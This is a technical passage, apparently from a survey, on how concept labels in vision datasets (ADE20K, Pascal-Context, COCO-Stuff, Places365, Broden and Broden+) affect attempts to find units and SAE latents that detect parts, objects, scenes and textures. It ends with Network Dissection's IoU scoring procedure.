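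The result also depends on how researchers extract information from the model's image representation. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that CLIP's text encoder identified object parts far less well than LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP's image encoder. The image representation contained information about the parts, but the text encoder used it poorly.

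### Small masks and coarse maps

In the 2016 study, larger parts had better-matching filters, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and average precision. The best combination of filters scored 72.3 for a horse's torso and 6.6 for its ear. Some fairly small but distinctive parts, such as bicycle wheels, also did well. The network may have learned better filters for large parts because they tended to matter more for recognising the object. The measurement may also favour large parts, because activation maps are often too coarse to outline a small one.

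For example, a late CNN layer might have a 7 by 7 activation map for a photograph 224 pixels wide and high. Each cell of the map then corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. A car wheel 32 pixels across in the photograph covers about 804 pixels. For simplicity, this example treats each cell as either active or inactive.

If the wheel fits exactly inside one cell and only that cell is active, the IoU is 804/1,024, or 0.79. Now move the car 16 pixels to the right and 16 pixels down, so that the wheel's centre lies on the corner where four cells meet. Each cell contains a quarter of the wheel:

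- If all four cells are active, they cover 4,096 pixels, and the IoU is 804/4,096, or 0.20.
- If only one is active, it shares 201 pixels with the wheel. The two together cover 1,627 pixels, so the IoU is 0.12.

No choice of cells gives an IoU above 0.20, even for a unit that responds perfectly to wheels. The drop in IoU is smaller for larger things. For a 160 by 64 pixel rectangular object that starts out aligned with the cells, the same move lowers the best possible IoU from 1 to 0.60.

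Earlier layers have finer maps. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the last three stages produce maps of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 for an image of this size. Li and colleagues used part masks to train all three stages, but they note that the features in the finer maps may be too simple to identify parts. The layers that can recognise a wheel may therefore have maps too coarse to outline it.

Transformers have a similar problem at the edges of their patches. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 26,459 DINOv2 patches on objects and found that 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part. The closer a patch was to a boundary between parts, the less clearly its features matched either part. The correlations were moderate (0.36 to 0.38 in absolute value), but they mean that enlarging the activation map cannot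 recover a sharp boundary. Rawlekar and colleagues instead took the boundaries from contrast in the image.

### Parts that come with their objects

Almost every picture of a car shows at least one wheel, so with image-level labels, a unit that detects cars and a unit that detects wheels would have nearly the same scores. Seven of PartImageNet's 13 part names, including "sail", "fin" and "engine", occur in only one group of objects. Every image in that dataset that contains a sail also contains a boat, so a unit's response to sails can be tested only on images of boats.

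Masks help distinguish units that respond to a part from units that respond to the whole object when the part is much smaller than the object. For example, a unit that responds to a whole car will be active on many pixels outside the wheels. Masks help much less with the body of a bottle or a snake, because the body is nearly the whole object.

Co-occurrence can also make a model appear to represent which parts belong to which objects. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested whether they could link latents for PartImageNet's groups of objects with latents for the right parts, for example "bird" with "wing". In one of their two set-ups, they recovered 62.5% of the correct links just by measuring how much of a part latent's activity fell in images where the object's latent was active, and 83% of the links proposed this way were correct. Their trained method scored about 89% on both measures. Still, plausible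 links are weak evidence that a model represents wings as parts of birds, because co-occurrence alone can produce so many of them.

In a transformer, even an activation at a part's location may reflect the rest of the object. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied classifiers whose decisions can be broken down into evidence from individual parts. When they replaced a part's pixels with a plain average colour, existing classifiers still attributed 75–95% of the original evidence to that part, so this evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image. The figure was 3% for their own model, which processes each part separately.

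The same check would work for a single unit. If a unit encodes wheels, covering a wheel should reduce the unit's activity there, whereas a unit that encodes cars may stay active. The check is imperfect because the outline of the missing part remains visible, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues noted when they blacked out parts to see which ones a network relied on.

Another option is to compare objects of the same kind. For some of its questions, *PARTONOMY* takes the wrong answer choices for a picture of an airplane from the parts of other airplanes, so a model cannot answer just by recognising an airplane. A unit could be tested in a similar way by comparing its responses to airplanes with visible engines and airplanes with hidden engines. PartImageNet has few pictures suited to this comparison, because He and colleagues removed images in which hidden parts or a bad viewpoint left nothing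 suitable to label.

Researchers can also test models on the same part across different objects, such as wheels on cars, bicycles and prams, but this needs part labels for many kinds of object. Pascal-Part labels parts for 16 kinds, and *CALICO* notes that less than 15% of ADE20K has part labels. PartImageNet++ covers far more kinds, but its labels are specific to each object, as in "cat: head" and "bird: head", so researchers still have to decide which of its roughly 3,300 parts are the same concept.

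## Datasets of objects and scenes

Vision researchers use "things" for countable objects with their own shape, such as cars, dogs and chairs, and "stuff" for shapeless regions, such as sky, grass, road and wall. Stuff covers most of the area of a typical photograph. Tests of vision models often use "object" for both things and stuff. Broden, for example, has no separate level for stuff, so a unit that matches "sky" counts as matching an object.

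### Things and stuff

*COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) lists five differences between things and stuff that earlier researchers had used. Things have a typical shape and size and parts with their own names, and people can count them. Stuff varies in shape and size, has no distinct parts, rarely comes in countable units and often has a strong texture. The difference in parts gives a simple test, since half a lawn is still grass but half a car is not a car.

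Some cases fit neither group well. A few people are things, but a large crowd can look like stuff. Caesar and colleagues note that furniture can also be either, depending on the picture. In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues use a third group, hybrids, for classes such as roads, which have clear edges but no standard shape.

Stuff classes also overlap with textures and materials. Caesar and colleagues' dataset has separate classes for brick, concrete and wooden walls, so a unit that matches the brick-wall class may encode the wall, the material or the pattern.

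### What a scene label adds to a list of objects

A scene is the kind of place an image shows, such as a kitchen, a beach or a street. *SUN Database* (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a place where a person can act or could go.

Some objects are enough to identify the scene. The SUN database is a collection of scene photographs, and people have outlined the objects in many of them. In this outlined set, every photograph with a bathtub shows a bathroom. Walls appear in 330 scene categories, so seeing a wall does little to identify the scene.

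A list of the objects in an image is often not enough to determine the scene label. Most people would still call a room a kitchen if its stove had been removed but it had a sink, counters and cupboards arranged for preparing food. A showroom with thirty stoves in rows is a shop, even though a stove is a typical kitchen object. The scene label adds information about how the objects are arranged and what people do there. The label also depends on framing, so if a photograph of the showroom shows only one fitted display kitchen, an annotator will probably choose "kitchen".

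Xiao and colleagues found real examples of this problem when they compared photographs by the kinds and numbers of objects in them. The ten most similar pairs in the database by this measure included an indoor stage and the outside of a mosque, both with many people, and a market and an archive, both with many boxes. They concluded that telling similar scenes apart also requires the layout and the appearance of the objects.

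To find out whether a unit encodes "kitchen" or "stove", a researcher needs pictures of a stove in a showroom and of a kitchen without a stove. A stove unit should be active for the showroom but not for the kitchen, and a kitchen unit should do the opposite. Ordinary photo collections contain few such pictures, which is one reason researchers also paste objects onto unusual backgrounds.

### ADE20K

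ADE20K has labels for things, stuff, parts and scenes on the same photographs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, chose images from the SUN, LabelMe and Places datasets to cover SUN's 900 or so scene categories. Because they selected the images by scene, the objects appear in their usual surroundings. The original version has 20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and 3,000 test images. There are 19.5 objects per image on average.

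A single expert annotator outlined and named everything. The annotator had no fixed list of classes, but kept a dictionary of names and added to it whenever something new appeared. The final dictionary had 2,693 classes of things and stuff and 476 classes of parts. Each object has its own mask, so two chairs side by side remain separate.

Parts can have parts of their own, as when a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car. The same name can also describe an object in one image and a part in another. For example, according to the dataset's website, a door is an object in a picture of a room but a part when it belongs to a car. Object masks and part masks are in separate files, so a researcher who tests for "door" with only the object files will miss the car doors.

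Only the validation images have complete part labels, so they are safer for testing parts, although there are ten times fewer of them.

Zhou and colleagues checked consistency by asking the annotator to label 61 images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. Differences in outlines, differences in names and missed objects each accounted for about 6% of the pixels. The naming differences came mostly from a few images, such as one in which the annotator called the same area "snow" and then "ground". A unit that responds perfectly to snow would score lower on that image if the snow was labeled "ground".

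Two outside annotators labelled 20 of the images, and their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the better annotator, most of the disagreement came from objects they had not outlined. Using one careful person made the labels more complete and consistent, but the whole dataset follows that person's choice of names.

Most of the 2,693 classes are too rare for testing a model, since only about 270 have more than 100 outlined examples. Many researchers use a smaller version, SceneParse150, with the 150 classes that cover the largest total area. It has 35 classes of stuff, which cover 60.92% of all pixels, and 115 classes of things, which bring the total to 92.75%. Because the classes are ranked by area, a small object can be left out even if it is common.

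Position in the image also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues found the most common class at each position, which gave a layout with sky at the top, then wall and building, and floor at the bottom. Predicting this layout for every image labels 20.9% of the pixels correctly. A unit that is active near the top of every photograph would therefore overlap with "sky" to some extent. Researchers can check for this by comparing the unit's responses to outdoor photographs with its responses to ceilings.

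ADE20K has far fewer examples per scene class than per object class. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019) counts 1,055 scene classes in the earlier release's 22,210 training and validation images, an average of about 21 images per class. The current release has 27,574 images and, according to the *ADE20K Dataset* page on GitHub, 365 scenes and 3,688 object categories. Results from the two releases are therefore not directly comparable, and researchers should state which one they used.

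### Pascal-Context and COCO-Stuff

Pascal-Context adds labels to the same 10,103 PASCAL photographs that have part masks in Pascal-Part. The original 20 object classes cover only 29.3% of the pixels, so Mottaghi and colleagues had six annotators spend three months labeling the rest. The annotators started with 80 names and added others when none fitted, ending with 540. When a tree was visible through a window, they could label the same pixels as both "tree" and "window".

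Researchers usually keep only the 59 most frequent classes in Pascal-Context. The photographs were originally used to test how well programs find the 20 PASCAL objects, so these objects are common and the range of places is limited. The dataset also has no scene labels. ADE20K has a wider range of places and objects, and the choice between the two datasets can change which concepts a model appears to represent.

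COCO-Stuff is much larger, with about 164,000 images. It adds 91 classes of stuff to the 80 classes of things in COCO. Caesar and colleagues fixed the list in advance because annotators who choose their own names label things inconsistently. In Pascal-Context, for example, one annotator may label a footbridge "footbridge" and another "bridge". A unit that responds to all bridges would then match neither label well. In COCO-Stuff, each pixel has exactly one label, and a hierarchy groups related classes, such as moss and trees under vegetation.

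To save annotators time, a program divided each image into 1,000 small regions that follow visible edges. Annotators then painted labels onto these regions with a brush, and the existing COCO outlines kept them from painting over objects that were already labelled. Labelling an image took about three minutes. When one annotator labelled ten images both this way and by careful freehand drawing, 96% of the pixels had the same label.

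Agreement between different people was lower. On 30 images, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 73.6% of the pixels on average. Caesar and colleagues quote 66.8% for ADE20K, so using a fixed list of labels probably helped.

COCO-Stuff's main advantage for testing models is its number of examples. It has 84 classes of stuff that each appear in at least 1,000 images, compared with 20 in ADE20K and 5 in Pascal-Context. But because its list of classes is fixed, uncommon kinds of stuff go into leftover classes such as "vegetation-other". There is little reason to expect a unit to match a class that people defined only by what it excludes.

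The stuff labels also record what surrounds each thing. Caesar and colleagues found that snowboards always appear in the middle of snow, so a unit that responds to snow would match "snowboard" well if judged only by image-level labels. A researcher could use the stuff labels to find controls, such as snowy pictures without snowboards. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) uses COCO-Stuff to study how models recognise objects outside their usual context.

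### ImageNet

The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 object names. It has far more examples than the datasets with masks, and many of its classes are very specific, such as individual dog breeds. This makes it useful for fitting linear probes and concept vectors.

Each ImageNet image has a single label, which does not describe the rest of the picture. A photograph labelled with a breed of dog may also show a sofa, a lamp and a person, so a researcher cannot assume that it is a negative example for "sofa". Researchers have to get masks from additions such as PartImageNet.

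ImageNet's objects are also unusually large. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the image the box around each object fills. The average for a class was about 36% in ImageNet, 24% in PASCAL and 9% in SUN. A probe that finds dogs reliably in ImageNet may therefore miss a dog that appears small in a street scene. Some ImageNet classes have the names of places, but these names do not always mean the same as in a scene dataset. In ImageNet, for example, "elevator" refers to the object, while a scene dataset may distinguish the inside of an elevator from the lobby outside it.

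Researchers can also train an SAE on ImageNet's images, without using the labels, and test it with masks from another dataset. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the activations of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, for ImageNet photographs. They then used ADE20K to test, patch by patch, whether single latents matched the dataset's classes.

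For 26.4% of the ADE20K classes, the best latent reached an average precision of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, reached this level for only 7.9% of the classes. A different type of SAE, trained so that small subsets of its latents can also reconstruct the activations, reached it for 40.5%. None of these methods used the ADE20K labels in training, so the SAEs' better match did not come from fitting to them. Still, most classes had no single latent that matched them well. Such a class could still be readable from the layer as a whole, as the comparison of SAEs with linear probes on bird features showed.

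A latent that is active only on grass can still have a low IoU with the "grass" mask if it misses much of the lawn. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found such gaps when they compared DINOv2 latents with labelled regions of stuff such as grass, ceilings and staircases. In ordinary SAEs, different latents often covered different patches of the same region, leaving holes in each activation map. When the researchers changed the training so that neighbouring patches tended to share latents, the maps covered regions more completely, but the SAEs reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

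### SUN397 and Places365

The category lists of the main scene datasets come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. Xiao and colleagues started with about 70,000 concrete words from it and kept those that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place". They dropped words without a clear visual identity, such as "workplace", and the names of particular places, such as New York, which left about 2,500 words. They then merged synonyms and made separate categories for the inside and outside of places where the two look different, such as churches. This gave 908 categories.

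To check the list, seven people wrote down every half hour what kind of place they were in, for a total of 284 hours. All 54 places they named were already on the list. This is good evidence that the list covers everyday life for people like them, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects an American, English-speaking view.

The list also includes skyscrapers, houses and hangars, which people can see as either objects or places. A photograph of a house could have "house" as its scene label and also a mask for the house as an object. If the house fills most of the frame, even comparing with masks will hardly distinguish the object from the scene.

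The full SUN database had 131,072 images in 2014, but 202 of its categories had fewer than 22 images each, which probably explains why the usual test version, SUN397, has only 397 categories. SUN397 contains 108,754 images, at least 100 per category. Many tests use a balanced subset of 39,700 images, 100 per category, which *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* describes.

People find these categories difficult too. When Xiao and colleagues asked online workers to choose among all 397, the most reliable workers were right 68.5% of the time, and a researcher who had helped build the database scored 70.6%. The workers recognised every bedroom but confused abbeys with churches and sandbars with beaches. If a probe makes the same mistakes, the labels may be limiting it more than the model's activations are.

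Places uses the SUN list but has many more photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, searched online for each category name combined with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", and found about 60 million candidate images. Online workers selected the images that matched the category, and a second round of checking rejected 25.4% of those.

For categories that still had too few images, the researchers trained an AlexNet on the accepted photographs and used it to search the remaining ones. Workers then checked the images that the network classified most confidently. This saved work but favoured pictures that an AlexNet could easily recognise. Finally, the researchers merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort", and had workers re-sort the images in 53 other pairs that people often confused.

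The Places dataset has more than 10 million images in 434 categories. Places365 contains the 365 categories with more than 4,000 images each. Its standard version has 1,803,460 training images, plus 50 validation images and 900 test images per category. Many scene networks learned from the training images, so the validation images are usually a better choice for testing those networks.

A single label may not fully describe a photograph of a scene. A network trained on Places365 classified one picture labelled "aquarium" as a restaurant. Zhou and colleagues note that such answers are often not really wrong, because an image can show several kinds of place, and they recommend giving images more than one label. In the first *SUN Database* paper, Xiao, Hays and colleagues (2010) had already studied how to detect smaller scenes within larger ones. If each image has only one label, a unit that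 correctly responds to the restaurant part of an aquarium will be marked wrong.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, original version | 25,210 | 2,693 things and stuff, 476 parts | masks, plus a scene label for the whole image |
| Pascal-Context | 10,103 | 540 things, stuff and hybrids | masks |
| COCO-Stuff | about 164,000 | 80 things, 91 stuff | masks |
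| ImageNet, standard version | about 1.2 million for training | 1,000, mostly things | the whole image |
| SUN397 | 108,754 | 397 scenes | the whole image |
| Places365, standard version | 1,803,460 for training | 365 scenes | the whole image |

### Objects in a network trained on scene names

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs from an earlier version of Places, with 205 scene names as the only labels.

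For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most and showed online workers only the regions to which it responded. The workers wrote down what the regions had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the shared concept to one of six groups, from simple lines and colours to objects and whole scenes. They could describe the concept in their own words, so the results did not depend on a fixed list of concepts.

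In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to different types of lamp. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object names had fewer units that detected whole objects and more that detected parts.

The 55% figure comes from one early CNN, and it may be too high because the workers saw only each unit's strongest responses. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues later tested on a separate dataset is stronger evidence that networks trained on scenes learn to detect objects.

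Zhou and colleagues also examined why the network had units for certain objects. For each scene category, they identified the object that best distinguished it from the others. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was in this way (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). The network seems to have learned objects largely because they helped it classify scenes.

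In a more direct test, researchers removed labelled regions from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the network's answer, until the answer became wrong. This network depended heavily on the bed to recognise a bedroom. The bed was among the last regions left in 87% of the bedroom pictures, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows.

Tests for objects and tests for scenes are therefore not independent. Suppose that beds are visible in 90% of the bedroom photographs in a probe dataset and in 2% of the other photographs. A unit that detects beds perfectly and encodes nothing else would distinguish bedrooms from other places with 94% balanced accuracy. A researcher who counted both "bed" and "bedroom" as concepts the model represents might count the same information twice.

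The overlap also appears in networks trained on objects. The 2016 *Places* paper trained linear classifiers on the activations of two VGG networks, one trained on ImageNet's object names and the other on Places365. The classifier chose the right one of the 397 SUN scene categories 48.3% of the time with the ImageNet network and 63.2% with the Places365 network, compared with about 0.25% for guessing. Training on scenes improves accuracy, but much of the information needed to name a scene is available without it.

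A stricter scene test would compare photographs of different scenes that contain the same object, such as bedrooms and hospital rooms with beds. A unit that detects beds perfectly would be active in both, so its balanced accuracy would fall to 50%. A unit or probe that still distinguished the rooms would have to be using something else, such as the layout or other objects. ADE20K could be used for this test because its images have both object masks and scene names. However, the original version has only about 21 images per scene class, so many comparisons would rest on a few photographs.

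## Merging datasets into one set of labels: Broden and its revision

None of the datasets described so far labels textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes on the same photographs. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit matches "striped" better than "sofa" therefore needs images from several of them and a single list of concepts. In 2017, Bau and colleagues built such a collection, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), with 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. *CLIP dissect*, a later tool for describing units, still includes a script for downloading it.

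### Five datasets, four sets of photographs

Broden takes its labels from five datasets, but Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part label the same photographs.

| Source | Images | Levels it labels in Broden |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 22,210 | scene, object, part |
| Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part | 10,103 | object, part |
| OpenSurfaces | 25,352 | material |
| Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) | 5,640 | texture |

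A program adds colour labels to all of the images. The counts for ADE20K, PASCAL and DTD come from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which later revised Broden. The count for OpenSurfaces is the total of 63,305 images minus those counts, assuming that the 2017 version used the same number of images from the other sources.

The build script that Bau and colleagues released downloads a fixed version of each dataset, such as the July 2016 release of ADE20K, so Broden lacks the images and classes added to ADE20K since then.

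### Matching the names

Datasets often use different names for the same thing, such as "aeroplane" and "airplane". ADE20K gives many of its classes a list of synonyms, and some OpenSurfaces classes have two names separated by a slash. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, so that every final class corresponds to one English word.

Some synonyms are too general for this. When the researchers first joined ADE20K with OpenSurfaces, "wheel" came up as another name for both a bicycle and a steering wheel. Merging on that word could have given bicycles, steering wheels and car wheels the same label. They therefore listed 29 synonyms to ignore, including "machine" for a car, "pot" for a flowerpot, "can" for a toilet and "mouse" for a computer mouse. (The released file has 30 pairs, but a later line overwrites one of them.)

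A second list in the released code sets preferred names, such as "bucket" for "pail" and "curb" for "kerb". According to a comment in the file, one of the researchers picked these pairs by hand from ADE20K's synonyms, choosing words that could usually replace each other without changing the meaning. One rule, meant to rename "windowpane" as "window", misspells the first word as "windopane", so it never applies to the correct spelling. The labels can still merge if ADE20K lists "window" as a synonym, but the merged class may keep the name "windowpane".

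The merge also drops words for position, such as "left" and "top", and the word "person" from names such as "person arm". This makes the classes larger but removes distinctions that a unit might encode. The merged "leg" class, for example, includes the legs of people, cats and horses. If human legs made up a third of the area labelled "leg", a unit active on exactly the human legs would have an IoU of only 0.33 with the class.

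### One pixel of a cat's leg

In a PASCAL photograph of a black cat, a pixel on the cat's left front leg falls inside Pascal-Context's mask for the cat. ADE20K also labels cats, and because the names match, the merge gives cats in both datasets the same label. The pixel's first label is therefore "cat", with no record of which dataset it came from.

Pascal-Part has a mask for the cat's left front leg. The merge drops the position and the kind of animal, which leaves "leg" as the second label. The third label, "black", comes from the program that names colours.

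The pixel has no texture, material or scene label, because neither PASCAL dataset records that the leg is covered in fur or what kind of place the cat is in. If a unit is active on the pixel, the pixel adds to the unit's overlap with "cat", "leg" and "black". The scoring skips the photograph when it compares the unit with textures, materials or scenes.

A pixel can also have several labels from the same category. For example, a pixel on the rim of a car's wheel can be labelled both "wheel" and "rim", as well as "car" and a colour.

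The last step removes every label that appears in fewer than ten images. Cats appear in many more than that, so the pixel keeps its object label. If it showed a kind of animal that appeared in only nine images, it would lose that label but keep "leg" and "black".

### The resulting classes

| Category | Classes | Sources | Average images per class | Images with no label in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
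| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 | about 72% |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 | about 49% |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 | at least 49% |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | at least 60% |
| Texture | 47 | DTD | 140 | about 91% |
| Colour | 11 | generated by a program | 59,250 | none |

The first four columns come from Bau and colleagues, and the last follows from the number of images in each source.

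The ten-image minimum removed most of the thousands of object names in ADE20K and Pascal-Context, leaving 584. It also removed the scene labels from many ADE20K photographs. The 468 remaining scene classes have about 38 images each, or about 17,800 in total, so roughly a fifth of the 22,210 ADE20K photographs have no scene label in Broden. Some of these never had one, because the code treats certain ADE20K scene names as "unlabelled".

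The average part appears in more images than the average object, probably because names such as "head" and "leg" apply to parts of many different things. The average colour appears in 94% of the images, and the average image contains more than ten of the eleven colours. Knowing that a photograph contains red therefore gives almost no information about it, so the colour labels are useful only with their masks.

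### Why the classes add up to more than 1,197

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the original paper, reports 1,197 classes. Neither paper explains the difference, but the released code suggests that some words belong to more than one category and count only once in the total.

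The code adds "-s" to scene names and "-c" to colour names, so the colour "orange-c" stays separate from the fruit, and a scene never merges with an object of the same name. The repeated names must therefore be among the objects, parts, materials and textures. Those four categories have 897 classes between them, but only 718 different names if the total of 1,197 is right.

Broden gives each word a single label number across all categories, and the scoring code assigns that number to one primary category, where the label has the greatest coverage. This probably merges two kinds of "door", since ADE20K labels doors as objects in rooms and as parts of cars. If room doors cover more area than car doors, every door in the dataset counts towards an object called "door".

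A unit that is active only on car doors would then be compared with all doors. If it matched well enough, it would count as an object detector, although it detects a part. The 234 part classes also include words whose primary category is "object", so 234 is too high a denominator for calculating the share of part concepts that a network has detectors for. Counting the classes by primary category avoids this problem.

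The plotting code removes the "-s" and "-c" endings before it draws a chart, so readers of published results need to check each label's category as well as the word.

### Files and image sizes

Broden comes in three versions, with square images 224, 227 or 384 pixels wide. The 224-pixel version matches the input size of VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet, and the 227-pixel version matches that of AlexNet. Each version has its own folder with an index file called index.csv.

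The scoring code accepts labels in four forms:

- one number for the whole image, as for a scene
- several numbers for the whole image, as for a DTD picture that is both "veined" and "cracked"
- one mask with a number at each pixel, as for objects, materials and colours
- several masks on top of each other, as for parts and parts of parts

The masks can have a lower resolution than the images. An example in the code's comments uses masks of 192 by 192 pixels, half the width and height of the largest images. This saves space and computing time, but it makes small parts harder to test. A door handle four pixels wide in the image would be two pixels wide in a half-size mask.

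### The 2018 revision

Xiao and colleagues revised Broden to train a network, called UPerNet, to label the scene, objects, parts, materials and textures in a new photograph all at once. They named this task Unified Perceptual Parsing. Their first example is a living room with a wooden coffee table, which has legs and a top, and a sofa with a knitted surface.

The original Broden was poorly suited to training a network because some classes had far more examples than others. Ten images may be enough to look for a unit that already responds to a concept, but they are very few for training a network to recognise it. Xiao and colleagues therefore merged or dropped many of the classes and called the result Broden+.

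| Category | Classes in Broden | Classes in Broden+ | Rule in Broden+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 | ADE20K's scene names converted to those of Places365 |
| Object | 584 | 335 | at least 50 images and 50,000 pixels |
| Part | 234 | 152 | at least 20 images |
| Material | 32 | 26 | similar materials merged, then at least 50 images |
| Texture | 47 | 47 | no change |
| Colour | 11 | none | left out |

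The minimum of 50,000 pixels for objects is modest. It averages 1,000 pixels per image over 50 images, or a square about 32 pixels wide. It mainly removes objects that appear in enough photographs but are tiny in most of them.

Xiao and colleagues also removed objects and parts by hand when the concepts were inconsistent. For materials, they merged stone with concrete, and clear plastic with opaque plastic, as in MINC.

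Unlike Broden, Broden+ records which object each part belongs to, and 77 of its object classes have parts. During training, UPerNet learns to label a part only inside the area of the whole object. To measure accuracy, the researchers average over the parts of each object and then across objects. They can therefore score table legs and cat legs separately, which Broden's merged "leg" label does not allow.

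The revision has 57,095 images, about 6,200 fewer than the original, and the whole difference appears to be in OpenSurfaces. The paper does not give a reason. Some of these photographs probably had no labels left after the revision dropped rare materials, and according to a comment in the original code, some OpenSurfaces images had no labels to begin with.

Xiao and colleagues divided the images into 51,617 for training and 5,478 for validation. They started with a random tenth of the images as the validation set, then repeatedly picked one image from each set and checked whether swapping them would bring the validation set's share of labelled pixels closer to 10%. This matters for rare classes, which a random split could leave almost entirely in one set.

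Broden+ can also serve as a probe dataset. Its classes have more examples, so a few unusual photographs affect the scores less. But its vocabulary is smaller: it omits 249 of Broden's 584 object classes, although Bau and colleagues expected in 2017 that future versions of Broden would add concepts. A unit that matched an omitted class in Broden would get a less suitable label with Broden+, or none.

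### Each level has its own photographs

In both versions, a concept's level largely determines which photographs are used to test it. Every texture comes from DTD's close-ups, every material from OpenSurfaces and every scene from ADE20K. If a model responds differently to textures and scenes, it could therefore be responding to the difference between close-ups and wide views.

This is a serious problem for linear probes and concept vectors if researchers take negative examples from the whole dataset. Suppose a probe for "striped" has 140 striped images as positive examples and the rest of Broden as negative ones. A probe that had learned only to recognise DTD's style of picture would classify all 140 as striped, along with the other 5,500 DTD images, which are only 8.7% of the negative examples. Its balanced accuracy would be about 96%, even though it could not distinguish stripes from dots.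 If the negative examples came only from DTD, its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Missing labels can introduce errors into a probe's training data. An ADE20K photograph of a bedroom with a wooden floor has no material labels, so if a probe for "wood" is trained with every unlabelled image as a negative example, some of those negatives will contain wood.

The IoU test avoids comparing a texture with photographs that have no texture labels. But a unit receives the label with the highest score, and the scores for different levels come from different photographs. Zhou and colleagues show an example from the fourth layer of an AlexNet trained on places. People described the unit as detecting windows, but its automatic label was the texture "chequered". The "chequered" score measures how well the unit picks out chequered close-ups from other DTD pictures, while the "window" score measures how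 well its active region fits the outlines of windows in rooms and streets. These tests differ in difficulty, so the higher "chequered" score does not show that the unit is more specific to chequered patterns than to windows.

The sources also affect one another through the activation threshold, which is set so that each unit is active at 0.5% of positions across all of Broden. DTD supplies 8.9% of the images, so a unit could reach that limit by being active at 5.6% of the positions in DTD and nowhere else. If a unit responded strongly to wire mesh in close-ups and slightly less strongly to windows in street scenes, the windows might all fall below the threshold. The same unit could score well for "window" if the researcher removed the DTD images and recalculated the threshold.

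Training UPerNet gave some direct evidence that the texture images differ from the others. Xiao and colleagues call them "non-natural images" and report that mixing them directly with the other photographs harmed the network's other tasks. They therefore trained the texture classifier last, on images reduced to about 64 by 64 pixels, and kept this training from changing the main part of the network. Because the finding concerns training, it does not show how much the difference distorts tests of existing models, but it does make it risky to assume that a unit that responds to a texture in a DTD picture will also respond to it in an ordinary photograph.

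The mixture of sources could also favour some networks over others. Some of ADE20K's photographs come from Places, so a network trained on Places has learned from pictures much like those Broden uses to test for objects and scenes. A network trained on ImageNet has learned from fewer such pictures. If the Places network has more object detectors, the similarity between its training and test pictures may be part of the reason.

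Researchers can check for such effects by calculating a unit's average activation separately for each source. A "dotted" unit that is almost equally active on all DTD pictures, and much less active elsewhere, probably encodes something about close-ups. For objects, they can also compare the unit's IoU on ADE20K and PASCAL photographs of the same class, since both sources label many of the same objects.

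A better dataset would have labels for several levels on the same photographs, and some of these labels already exist. OpenSurfaces has object and scene names as well as materials. The released code can read these names, although Broden uses only the materials. Cimpoi and colleagues added texture words for many of the same surfaces. Combining these labels would let researchers test whether a unit responds to wood, to tables or to a grained pattern without changing the kind of photograph, though only for the surfaces that workers chose to outline.

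## Scoring a model against concepts of different sizes

Broden's concepts range from door handles a few pixels wide to colours that cover a tenth of the dataset. Network Dissection, the method Bau and colleagues published with Broden, scores all of them with one formula and one cut-off. The formula limits how high a unit can score on a very large concept, even if the unit responds to nothing else.

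### The procedure in full

The first step sets a separate activation threshold for each unit, because units differ in their typical activation levels. A program runs every image through the network, collects the unit's activations at all positions, and finds the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of them, which Bau and colleagues write as P(a > T) = 0.005. But this rule also makes every unit active on about the same share of the dataset, whether it encodes something common or rare.

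The program then enlarges each activation map to the mask's size by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest original values. It places each original value at the centre of the image area that could have influenced it. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit may respond to something off-centre in that area, which misplaces the enlarged map by a few pixels. The unit's active region for image x, M(x), consists of the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T.

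The program compares this region with L(x), the mask of a concept in the same image:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The program adds up the overlaps and the combined areas across images, then divides the first total by the second, so the score is not an average of per-image scores. The sums include only images with at least one label in the concept's category.

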